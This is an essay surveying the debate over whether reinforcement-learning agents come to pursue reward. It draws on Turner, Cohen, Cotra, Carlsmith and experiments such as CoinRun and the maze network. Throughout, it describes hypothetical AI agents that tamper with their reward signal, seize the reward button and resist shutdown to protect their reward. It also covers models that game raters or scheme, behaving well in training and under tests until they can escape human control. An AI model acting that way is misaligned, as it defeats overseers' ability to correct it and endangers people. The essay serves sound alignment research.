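PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different things. The critic predicted high reward at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible there, and its prediction peaked just before the wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. A policy aiming for the place the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall, but this one went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. A policy could therefore pursue something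 other than reward even when the critic trained with it had learned to predict reward correctly.

The same mismatch appeared in other games. In one, agents opened chests for reward and needed a key for each chest. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

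In the 2016 boat race, the agent collected points at the expense of the task, whereas the CoinRun agents missed the reward itself. A planner like AIXI with the same training would not have known whether the coin or the end of the level produced reward, but touching the coin on the way takes almost no extra time, so it would have tried the coin first. The trained networks ran past it. This is good evidence that policy-gradient training can produce a competent agent that doesn't choose actions for their expected reward. It is much weaker evidence about larger models, because the CoinRun agents were feedforward networks that received only the game's pixels and had no information about how their training worked.

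The experiment also doesn't show that the networks contained a search process aimed at a goal of their own. Langosco and colleagues stated that they had not demonstrated this, which is known as mesa-optimization. Laurent Orseau, who had described the delusion box with Ring in 2011 and later joined the project, separately tested whether behaviour looks goal-directed. His test compares how well two models predict a path through a grid: an agent heading for some goal, and a device that merely maps situations to actions. The test gave the agent model a probability of 99.99 percent for a policy that went to the goal's old location, but only 7 percent for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. But the test uses only the path, so a policy that had learned a simple rule to keep going right could also be classified as an agent.

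### Turner's account of what reward does

Alex Turner, who had proved theorems about optimal policies, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that he doubted maximizing an objective was a natural way to think about aligning advanced AI. In July 2022 he published *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), an essay that became the standard statement of the case against expecting trained agents to pursue reward. He recalled that he had believed agents optimize reward even after doing a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning.

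He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating than eat without getting the reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward, so the definition covers more than agents that choose actions the way AIXI does.

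Turner's essay argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward intrinsically and above all else, and that designers should stop thinking of reward as a measure of how good an outcome is. He writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it changes the network to make certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't always true.

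In the pizza example, someone thinks that dinner with friends will be fun, remembers that the pizza shop is nearby, takes out their wallet and eats a slice. The taste triggers reward, and the brain becomes more likely to repeat the decisions and the thoughts about friends, shops and food that led there. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that motive and made them more of a reward optimizer. On this account, the effect of reward depends on what the agent was computing when the reward arrived.

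Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each reward updates the network, strengthening computations such as recognizing trash, grabbing it and taking it to the bin. Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. Once the robot is capable enough to understand the button, it can predict that if it pressed the button itself, the update would make it more likely to press again. But this prediction gives it a reason to press only if it already wants updates, and its training has strengthened an interest in trash.

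He added that the robot would have a reason to leave the button alone. If it wants trash in bins and can foresee that pressing the button would make it want button presses instead, it would expect pressing to leave more trash lying around. Most other goals would give an agent the same reason. His collaborator Quintin Pope noted, however, that such a robot might well seize the button to prevent anyone from changing its goals. It would then be seeking power, and from the outside would look much like the planner in Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's argument.

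Turner's button argument goes further than the rest of his case, which only denies that reward pursuit is guaranteed. If the argument is right, an agent that first learns to care about its task will tend to keep caring about it, which makes reward pursuit improbable. But the agent has to acquire a strong interest in the task before it either stumbles on the button or understands it. The two-number policy in the button example has no such protection, and after a few accidental presses it presses the button most of the time. For that case, Turner proposed keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee the effects of pressing it, just as parents keep cocaine away from a crib.

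Jacob Cannell, commenting on Turner's essay, argued that an agent that can predict how an update would change it can surely also predict the reward, and so would pursue it. But an agent can predict reward without wanting it, and Turner's argument requires only the ability to predict. Turner did agree that agents would probably value reward to some extent, as a secondary motive.

Steven Byrnes, who later replied to Silver and Sutton, liked the essay but would have written that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward, rather than that it won't. He also thought reinforcement learning was too diverse for confident claims about all its agents. His wording fits the evidence better than Turner's, because the button argument describes one plausible course of learning and Turner didn't estimate how often real training would follow it.

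The other claim, that reward is only a chisel that shapes the agent, has also been partly accepted. *Two notions of a goal* agrees that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward itself, but maintains that reward is still the measure of success they optimize. One reason is that an agent that never stops learning has to keep weighing known options against untried ones, which is hard to explain without such a measure. The disagreement matters less for a network whose training has ended.

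### Why training does not guarantee a reward maximizer

Some results in reinforcement learning do prove that an algorithm will find the best policy for a given reward. Turner's example was value iteration, which keeps an estimate of the value of every situation and repeatedly updates each one from the situations that can follow it. A large, distant reward therefore gradually raises the estimates for all the situations leading to it. Suppose taking a drug on the other side of the world gives a reward of 1,000, the journey takes 100 steps, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99. The drug is worth about 366 at the starting point, while staying home for a reward of 1 per step is worth 100 in total, so the agent sets out for the drug once the estimates have settled.

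Turner argued that if such a theorem applied to people, their learning would force them to become addicts. It doesn't apply because the proofs assume that the learner's information covers every situation and action. An agent that tried every action in every situation would soon kill itself. Language models can't try everything either, because a model with 50,000 options for each piece of text has about $10^{94}$ possible replies that are 20 pieces long.

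This argument shows only that the conclusion is not guaranteed, since a theorem's conclusion can be true even when its assumptions are false. Networks also generalize, so they may seek reward in ways they have never tried in exactly that form. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that limited exploration would lead an agent to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition.

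Byrnes replied that an agent might adopt the task as its goal after its first few examples and from then on avoid situations that would change that goal. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if reward and task differ only in rare and dramatic cases, such as seizing control of the reward, but less plausible if they differ slightly all the time. When people rate a model's answers, for example, a model that reasons about what will impress the raters could almost always score a little higher than one that just tries to answer well, so each update would favour that reasoning.

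Another argument for expecting reward optimizers is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner agreed, but pointed out that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Selection alone therefore gives a reward optimizer no advantage over an agent that pursues the goal or one that pursues red objects.

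This is hard to dispute as long as the correlation is perfect, but selection can distinguish reward from its correlates when they do not always occur together. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of CoinRun's levels broke the correlation, and agents learned to go for the coin. The same logic works against Turner's argument if training often rewards agents for something other than the task. If a coding model regularly gets high scores for programs that pass faulty tests, its updates favour passing tests over writing correct code.

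Turner also answered a form of the selection argument that asks why an agent wouldn't think early in training that putting away trash will lead to reward, and have that thought reinforced. He replied that if the agent works in a blue room, one could just as well ask why it doesn't come to care about blue walls. The comparison works for an agent that only does one task in one room. Once the agent moves to a green room, blue walls no longer accompany its reward, whereas reward is by definition present whenever the agent is rewarded. Turner conceded something close to this elsewhere in the essay. If an agent trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them could reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task reinforces only its own skills.

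Evolution is his best-known counterexample to the claim that selecting for something always produces agents that pursue it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly don't try to maximize it. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, but it is weak evidence about how likely neural networks are to pursue reward. Hubinger and colleagues, who used the same comparison, said in a footnote that they didn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

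One difference is that early humans had no concept of genes. A commenter on Mikulik's essay imagined a light in the corner of everyone's vision that came on whenever they did something good for their genetic fitness. People with such a light might well have evolved to care about it. A language model that has read about reinforcement learning is in some ways more like those imagined people than like real humans.

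Turner's essay also draws on how people learn within their own lifetimes, which resembles machine learning more than evolution does. Most people who know about drugs don't pursue them at the expense of everything they care about. However, Christiano doubted that reward accounts for all human motivation, and one of Turner's footnotes gives a possible counterexample. It suggests that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward, a reward optimizer by Turner's definition would make the same choice. Turner didn't think pleasure and reward were the same, but said he didn't know how they were related.

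### AIXI as the exception

Turner agreed with the earlier researchers about AIXI itself. He wrote that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. He thought this had no practical relevance because AIXI is explicitly a reward maximizer and, as far as he knew, no real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI or AIXItl in the limit. In the comments, he named AIXI and other planners with a hard-coded goal as the known exceptions to his argument and predicted that such approaches would not produce general AI.

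This accepts Ring and Orseau's deduction but rejects the premise that would extend it to trained networks. But "as far as I know" indicates only a lack of evidence. His dismissal also depends on a forecast about how developers will build powerful AI, and people who expect systems like MuZero to prevail dispute that forecast.

Turner set several limits on his argument. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. Model-free methods don't learn a model of the environment to plan with. He expected his main points to apply to other methods too, but thought the choice of method would substantially affect an agent's values. He allowed that some algorithm might reliably produce reward optimizers. He also said he had not analysed what happens when developers start from a pretrained language model, a question he returned to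 in 2025. This was the most important gap, because most of the experiments that followed were on pretrained language models.

### Whom the essay answered

Turner's essay quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook and other well-known reinforcement learning texts that describe learning as maximizing reward. He took this as evidence of a false belief about trained agents, but the same sentences can describe what the training algorithm optimizes. One commenter suggested always specifying whether "target" means the algorithm's or the policy's, and predicted that most researchers would then give sensible answers. Turner had also cited *Reward is enough* as proof that experts didn't understand the point. After rereading the paper, he provisionally withdrew the comment and said he had misread part of it, though he still disagreed with some of it.

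Hubinger and his co-author Chris van Merwijk said their 2019 paper had already made the basic point, and Hubinger added that most serious alignment researchers understood it. Turner replied that he kept having to explain it, and that a senior researcher had recently made the mistake in private correspondence. He also objected to the term "base objective" because he didn't think reward was an objective at all. Van Merwijk considered this a matter of terminology. The 2019 paper does clearly separate reward from the network's goal. Turner went further than the paper by predicting that trained agents probably wouldn't strongly optimize any reward signal, whether the designers' or one of their own.

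In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that includes statements resembling the AIXI picture. In item 18, he warns that an AI strongly optimizing a reward signal will kill people, because it can produce high reward by deceiving or replacing the humans who provide it. In item 19, he writes that current methods, to the extent they work at all, can align a system only with functions of its sense data and reward, and that a powerful AI optimizing any of these would take permanent control of its reward button. Turner later criticized both items and thought Yudkowsky had not fully grasped that reward isn't the target.

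But in item 16 of the same list, Yudkowsky rejects the assumption that Turner was attacking. He denies that training hard on a loss function creates an AI that keeps pursuing it in new environments, and gives evolution as the example. His warning in item 18 applies "even if" the AI ends up perfectly aligned with its reward signal. He was therefore arguing both that instilling reward as a goal probably wouldn't work and that it would be fatal if it did. Turner has a better case against item 19, which implies that designers know how to make a system care about reward but not about things in the world. He answered that they don't know how to do either.

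His criticism applies more directly to earlier work, such as Dewey's claim that reinforcement learning can only define reward maximizers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called reinforcement learning an unpromising way to give an AI good values because it typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal and so tends to wirehead. Both treated the premise about training as part of what reinforcement learning is.

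### Inside a network that solves mazes

If Turner was right, a trained network should contain several learned tendencies that different situations activate, and no central calculation of reward. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for such tendencies in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner was a co-author, so this was not an independent test.

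The network has 3.5 million weights and was trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. When the researchers placed the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They studied about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reached a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner.

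Mini and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the straight-line distances from the corner and from the fork to the cheese, and from the number of steps through the maze from the fork to the cheese. Predictions based on these distances were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after allowing for the number of steps. Seeing cheese close by apparently made the mouse more likely to go for it, even if walls made the route long.

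The researchers then looked about halfway through the network, where its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, which they called channels. By eye, they identified 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To check this, they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from a different maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in another place in the different maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not only, by representing where the cheese is.

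Next they tried to steer the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to +5.5. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and headed for the corresponding part of the maze. Sometimes it ignored this false cheese too, and it was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the top right corner.

They measured control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of taking the right step at each point on the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At those rates, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is about 1.3 percent and 2.6 percent. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

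These results fit Turner's picture well. The network has at least two tendencies, their strength depends on the situation, and changing its internal record of the cheese redirects it with no change in reward. But the researchers looked for a representation of the cheese and did not test for one of reward. The results also fit Hubinger and colleagues' simpler idea that a network may learn a stand-in for the base objective.

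Neither CoinRun nor the mazes gave an agent the choice that Turner's definition describes, between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. The cheese was the only source of reward in the maze, and the network had no button that would deliver reward directly and no way to learn that one existed. By contrast, a language model can read the code that grades its work and sometimes edit it.

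## The case for keeping the reward-maximizer picture, 2020–2026

The maze network had no way to find out where its reward came from, but an agent that works among computers, cameras and people could learn a great deal about this. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that, given a few assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would come to pursue the reward signal itself. They reasoned that the agent has to learn its goal from what it observes, and no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is to receive the signal.

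### What the reward refers to

Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, which sets aside the usual worry that designers will measure the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the digits and sends the result to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions change the number.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen described an agent whose reward is set by a camera reading a number on a box. The agent would form two hypotheses. Under the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box, and under the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit the agent's history equally well as long as nothing has come between the camera and the box. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper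 with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the distal model.

Once the agent controls what the camera sees, it has reason to keep that control for as long as possible. Cutting the risk of losing the camera from one in a million to one in ten million still raises its expected reward, so it always has reason to add more protection against comets, accidents or people. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter concluded that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

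One of the podcast's hosts asked why the agent wouldn't just rewrite the memory cell that holds its reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch the agent off, so tampering brings high long-term reward only if the agent can also stop people from interfering. The other host suggested showing the agent fake numbers during training and telling it that they don't count. But the trainers would need a signal to mark the fakes, such as a button, and the proximal model could then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". Cohen thought enough complications like this might lead an agent to dismiss the proximal model, and he wanted researchers to look into it.

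A rough calculation gives an idea of how much complication that would take. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work, would earn 1 by controlling the camera, and gives up at most one unit of reward to run the test with the paper. If it gives the proximal model probability $p$ and has $N$ steps left, the test is worthwhile when $0.4\,pN > 1$, or

$$p > \frac{2.5}{N}$$

With a million steps left, the agent runs the test if it gives the proximal model more than a 1 in 400,000 chance of being true. AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length, so the proximal model would have to be about 19 bits longer than the distal one before the agent skipped the test. With five steps left, the agent runs the test only if it considers the proximal model more likely than not. These figures assume that the agent could safely seize the camera once it knew the answer, which is the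 assumption most favorable to testing.

Cohen listed six assumptions in the interview. The right-hand column compares them with a network trained by policy gradient.

| Assumption | How a policy-gradient network may fail it |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | It may never receive reward as an input, and may do its tasks without any such hypothesis |
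| It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows what information is worth | It may explore by chance, or only in ways that training happened to favour |
| It has no large built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended | Training may strengthen an interest in the task before the network can represent the signal |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | If nobody shows it any reward after training, a test has no result to report |
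| Some course of action would let it take control | This depends on the agent's surroundings and access, whatever the training method |
| It can beat less capable opponents wherever winning is possible | This depends on its ability, whatever the training method |

Cohen gave an example that fails the third assumption. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and records the winner. A rational chess agent would therefore never test the more complex hypothesis. Cohen had also designed an agent to break the second assumption, so he knew that capable agents don't have to satisfy it, but he expected normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

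The CoinRun agents also broke the second assumption, by running past a coin that they could have tested with very little effort. Cohen answered that such agents aren't open-minded enough. When two goals have been indistinguishable so far, a rational agent tries the more plausible one and corrects itself if no reward follows, and he expected agents that can't do this to be less capable. But he added that the agents in some of these experiments couldn't have corrected themselves, because they no longer received reward. This concession is important because it also covers a language model whose developers have stopped training it and show it no score.

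Cohen also replied directly to Turner, using the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to spend its first attempts finding out what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. The agent can interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. Cohen then asked whether an agent could become much better than any person at getting reward without trying to, and said it would take tremendous evidence to convince him.

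Turner's comparison with evolution is one answer to the second point, but Cohen replied that evolution is slow and that future algorithms will discard policies that earn less much more quickly. The video games are harder for Turner to dismiss, because an agent that learns new goals from feedback while it works must track that feedback, and an agent that cares only about the displayed score has a reason to falsify the display.

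Written instructions are another possible way, besides feedback, to give an agent a new goal. Cohen said in the Hear This Idea interview that he had seen no convincing proposal for turning a written instruction into a program that acts on it as intended. Language models now follow written instructions well enough to do useful work. They are not the kind of program he had in mind, and nobody can guarantee that they follow the intended meaning, but their users don't have to specify each task through a number on a screen.

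### The argument reaches policymakers

In *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford article about the 2022 paper, Cohen asked whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions and whether lawmakers could prevent the deployment of agents that don't. He took up the second question in "Regulating advanced artificial agents", a 2024 article in *Science* with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They proposed that governments not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. They argued that safety tests would be unlikely to reveal the danger, because a capable agent could recognize a test and behave well until it had an opportunity to remove human control.

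The *Science* article describes what follows if people give an advanced system the objective of maximizing its reward and can then withhold that reward. It extends the warning to any long-term planner, since a planner with some other goal would also have reasons to avoid interference. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on trained networks having reward as their goal, but it does depend on their becoming long-term planners of some kind.

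Bengio's support is notable because his background is in deep neural networks, for which he shared the 2018 Turing Award, rather than in idealized agents. In a 2023 essay on how rogue AIs may arise, he used wireheading as an example, arguing that an AI that could set its own reward would also have an incentive to prevent people from turning it off. In 2025 he and several colleagues, including Cohen, argued against building superintelligent agents at all. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

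Bengio and his colleagues discussed agents that learn the wrong goal as well as agents that tamper with their reward. If Turner is right that a trained network is unlikely to have reward as its goal, that greatly weakens their warning about tampering but strengthens the one about unintended goals. So Bengio can keep his conclusion about reinforcement learning without the AIXI picture, and critics of that picture need a separate argument to answer him.

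### Networks that learn to act like ideal agents

An agent that maximizes expected reward over some known range of tasks, as AIXI does over all computable environments, is called Bayes-optimal for that range. Training can push a network towards this behaviour without anyone programming it by hand. Suppose a network sees a few tosses of a coin and has to predict the next one, with a new coin each time. If every bias is equally likely, the best prediction after three heads and one tail is a 67 percent chance of heads. Any other prediction is less accurate on average, so training moves the network towards 67 percent.

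In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik, who wrote "Utility ≠ Reward", tested how closely trained networks match Bayes-optimal agents, working with Shane Legg and other DeepMind colleagues. They trained networks with memory on prediction problems and on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. They could calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour for these problems exactly, and the networks came close to it. They also found that the network's memory and the ideal agent's beliefs had a similar structure, in that each system could approximately simulate the other.

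*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), whose co-authors include Hutter, Orseau and Veness, trained networks on data generated by universal Turing machines, which included patterns from a very wide range of programs. The results suggested that networks can learn general prediction strategies this way. These networks approximated the part of AIXI that predicts, but they took no actions and pursued no reward.

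Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, tested how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, makes decisions. The transformer has to name a hidden target, and before answering it can call tools that return unreliable evidence. A correct answer earns a reward that shrinks with the cost of the calls, and a wrong one earns nothing. The costs, the reliability of the tools and the odds of each target change from episode to episode, so no fixed routine works every time. The researchers used the reward to update the network but didn't show it to the network during the task.

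The ideal agent for this task plans several calls ahead, and a small example shows why that helps. Suppose the target is A with probability 75 percent and B with probability 25 percent. Each call to a tool identifies the target correctly 70 percent of the time and reduces the reward for a correct answer by 2 percent. Answering A immediately has an expected reward of 0.75. Calling once and then answering lowers this to 0.735, because A remains more likely even if the tool points to B. An agent that plans only one call ahead therefore answers immediately. But two results for B would make B more likely than A, so calling once, and calling again only if the first result is B, raises the expected reward to about 0.783.

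Wu and colleagues compared the trained networks with four such decision rules in situations where the rules disagree. Networks rewarded only for the final outcome made choices closest to the ideal planner's, while those rewarded for immediate progress after each call came closest to the short-sighted rule. As the researchers gave each call more credit for later progress, the network switched from resembling the short-sighted rule to resembling the ideal planner when later progress counted for between 50 and 70 percent. A small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, showed the same contrast between the two kinds of reward, including on descriptions the researchers reworded after training.

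This is good evidence against a crude version of Turner's argument, in which networks trained by policy gradient learn only habits. Here a network trained on reward learned to weigh evidence and act as though it were looking several steps ahead. Networks trained on different rewards had about equally accurate internal estimates of the hidden target but made different decisions, so reward apparently changed how they used their information more than the information itself.

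The comparison doesn't show what the networks were trying to achieve, if anything. Wu and colleagues state that it identifies the closest of the candidate rules, not a unique internal algorithm. In this task, an agent that wants reward and an agent that wants to answer correctly using few resources make the same choices. None of the tools can alter the score, so even a perfect reward maximizer couldn't tamper with it.

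Adding a tool whose description promised full reward for any answer would distinguish a reward maximizer from an agent that wanted correct answers. The reward maximizer would call the tool at once, while the other agent would ignore it. Bayes-optimal behaviour on the training tasks does not determine what a trained network would do. It might call the tool, ignore it, or respond unpredictably because it had never seen anything like it.

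The bandit results come slightly closer to AIXI, because the payoffs in a bandit problem are both the reward and the information the agent learns from, so a network that plays well has to keep track of reward. It would presumably also follow payoffs that an experimenter displayed but no longer used for training, so the displayed payoff describes its goal better than the number in the update rule does. In Cohen's argument, an agent would tamper with the displayed payoff.

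### Planning by predicted reward

Even if training doesn't produce a planner, engineers can build one. Steven Byrnes expects powerful AI to have a learned model of the world that proposes plans and a second component that rates them. But he has pointed out that such an agent usually rates plans with a learned value function, which estimates how good things will be, rather than with the reward function its programmers wrote. A value function can learn to rate a half-formed idea, such as building a new kind of microscope, but programmers could hardly write a reward function that does so.

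The value function learns from reward, so with unlimited experience it might come to match reward. Byrnes doesn't think anyone can assume this for an advanced agent, because the world changes, the agent can try only a tiny fraction of the possible actions, and some actions can't be undone. The agent would then be pursuing its own estimate of value, which could differ from reward in important ways. His reply to Silver and Sutton makes clear that he still considers such agents dangerous, so he is defending planning as a model of future AI more than the claim that the plans will aim at reward.

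Turner's critics have raised the same issue with AlphaZero, which plans its moves by searching through possible continuations. In a 2024 exchange, one of them objected that Turner's essay treats planning systems as annoying exceptions, when planning is what a highly intelligent system would do. AlphaZero's network estimates who will win from a given position, and the search uses those estimates. A longer search reaches the actual end of a game more often, and with enough search, mistakes in the estimates no longer affect the result. The critic therefore called the network a cache, a store of results that the search would otherwise have to recompute.

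Go and chess programs that search as AlphaZero does also play as the reward-maximizer picture predicts. Their reward depends only on winning, not on the margin, so they give up territory or pieces when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, and they take big risks when they are behind. A program that had merely learned to value capturing pieces would not play this way.

Turner replied that AlphaZero as a whole still doesn't optimize for reward. Its network learned from past rewards, and the search mostly relies on that network, so the system could be pursuing something that was correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He agreed that if the system chose its actions mainly by searching over reward itself, as AIXI does, reward would be the target. The remaining disagreement is about how much the system's decisions depend on runtime search and how much on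 what the network has already learned.

Suppose the network overrates captures. It gives a capture a 60 percent chance of winning and a quiet move 50 percent, but the capture loses by force six moves later. An eight-move search finds the loss and chooses the quiet move. If the loss comes thirty moves later, the search stops before reaching it and relies on the network's evaluations, so the overestimate may decide the move. More search corrects more of these errors, but no chess program can search from the opening to the end of every game.

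The critic has the better case on behaviour, since reward explains AlphaZero's style of play better than any simple substitute does. But that reward is winning according to the rules in AlphaZero's own model of the game. The model contains no computer, memory cell or programmers, so AlphaZero would never find a plan to tamper with its score, however long it searched. This is the chess agent that Cohen exempted from his argument. Search on predicted reward therefore leads to wireheading only if the agent's model of the world includes the machinery that produces the reward. AIXI's hypotheses include that machinery, and a planner that works in offices and data centres would probably need to represent it too.

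The exchange also bears on whether the earlier researchers were careless. Turner has criticized Bostrom for saying that reinforcement learning creates agents that want reward. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described a particular kind of learner, one that gradually improves an evaluation function, and gave a backgammon program as an example. DQN and AlphaGo, the most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s, also used learned estimates of future reward to help choose actions, so it was reasonable then to expect more advanced AI to resemble them. The developers of the leading language models mostly chose policy-gradient methods instead, though Turner's supporters can fairly reply that Williams had published those methods in 1992.

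Some newer systems learn a model of the world but don't search it at runtime. Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method, learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience simulated with that model. One commentator predicted that Dreamer would make the mouse in the cheese maze more like a reward maximizer than the network that Langosco and colleagues trained, because Dreamer's designers had worked harder on an algorithm that finds high reward.

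Turner judges whether an agent is a reward maximizer by its share of runtime search, and a Dreamer policy would not count as one. But training on imagined experience weakens another of his arguments, that training can't reinforce actions an agent never tries. Cohen's example is sperm banks. Evolution hasn't adapted people to want to donate, because sperm banks are recent and evolution acts only through real lives. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks and adjust the policy in advance.

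The same applies to the button example, in which most short training runs never included a press. If a learned model supplied 5,000 imagined episodes, the policy would almost certainly press the button in some of them, but the model would have to predict the reward for a press that had never happened. If it predicted no reward, the policy would learn nothing from the imagined presses, but the policy could learn to press the button before ever doing so in a real episode if the model had learned enough about buttons and rewards elsewhere to predict a reward of 10.

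### Aiming at the score

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most influential case based on selection. In a 2022 report she imagined a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, with people rating its work. Alex becomes capable enough to understand that it is a machine learning model, how its training works and what its raters are like. Cotra argued that Alex would then score best by "playing the training game", that is, using this understanding to get high ratings whether or not the result is what people intended.

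The argument depends on raters making predictable mistakes, such as preferring a pleasant falsehood. Lukas Finnveden raised this small but constant gap between reward and task in reply to Byrnes. Each mistake slightly favors a model that aims at the score over an honest one.

A version of the two-number policy shows how strong this pressure is. Suppose the policy chooses between the correct answer and the answer the raters will like, and the two differ on 3 percent of tasks. The average reward is then 1 for pleasing the raters and 0.97 for being correct. At a learning rate of 0.1, a policy that initially aims to please 10 percent of the time would reach 50 percent after about 2,200 episodes if it followed the average update. A policy that starts at 0.1 percent would need about 169,000. Training always favors pleasing the raters, but how far it shifts the policy in a given number of episodes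 depends heavily on how often the model already aims at the score.

That dependence partly supports Cotra's argument, because a language model has read about raters, graders and reinforcement learning before this training begins and may already produce some reasoning about what will score well. It also supports the reply from Turner and others that selection arguments draw large conclusions without estimating how strong the selection is, how long training lasts or what the network was doing beforehand. Aiming to please is an option for the toy policy from the beginning, but in a real network many other changes could also recover the missing 3 percent, such as learning a few specific topics on which raters prefer a particular answer.

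In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also worked at Open Philanthropy, distinguished four kinds of model that could score highly in training. The first pursues the goal its trainers intended. The second pursues some other goal that happened to earn high scores, like the agents that ran to the end of CoinRun's levels. The third pursues reward within the current episode. The fourth, which he called a schemer, pursues reward only as a means, because scoring well keeps its goals from being changed and helps it gain power later.

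Carlsmith thought training could plausibly produce models that aim at reward. A capable model needs some concept of its training anyway, so a goal that refers to reward might take few additional weights to represent. But aiming at reward takes extra computation, as Hubinger and colleagues had argued. Carlsmith put the probability of schemers at about 25 percent if developers used standard methods to train goal-directed models that were sophisticated enough to scheme.

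His fourth category shows why a high score, or even clear evidence that a model is aiming at the score, doesn't establish that the model wants reward. One writer imagined aliens training a human captive to predict alien text by operating on the captive's brain after every wrong answer. If the aliens leave the answers in view, the captive will copy them and score very well. But the captive doesn't care about the score and only wants to avoid surgery and escape.

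Cotra's conclusion is also compatible with Alex wanting either reward or something else. If Alex wants reward, it has a reason to take control of the reward once it can, as Cohen argues. If it wants something else, it has a reason to score well until people rely on it and then pursue that other goal. The two motives lead to different behaviour once scoring well serves no further purpose. A model that wants reward on the current episode would keep pursuing it, much as BoMAI does, and would have no interest in what happens afterwards. Carlsmith considered such models less worrying than schemers for this reason.

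Developers can also change what training selects for by correcting the reward hacking they notice, so the model that training would otherwise produce may never be released. This is a serious objection to any forecast that assumes a fixed training procedure. But such corrections can teach a model that understands its training to avoid only the exploits that developers notice.

### A question of degree

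One AI researcher, discussing Turner's essay, doubted that "Is reward the optimization target?" has a yes-or-no answer. He compared it to asking whether a training algorithm converges, which depends on the algorithm, the data and how long it runs. He thought it fair to say that reward is the target of an agent that plans by optimizing a reward function, but he did not extend this to every agent that reinforcement learning produces.

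Others have narrowed Turner's claim, as Byrnes did with "won't necessarily", until hardly anyone would dispute it. Cohen could accept the narrower claim, since he attached six assumptions to his own conclusion. But the disagreement about Turner's essay is mostly over how likely a capable agent is to aim at reward, and the narrower claim doesn't include a probability.

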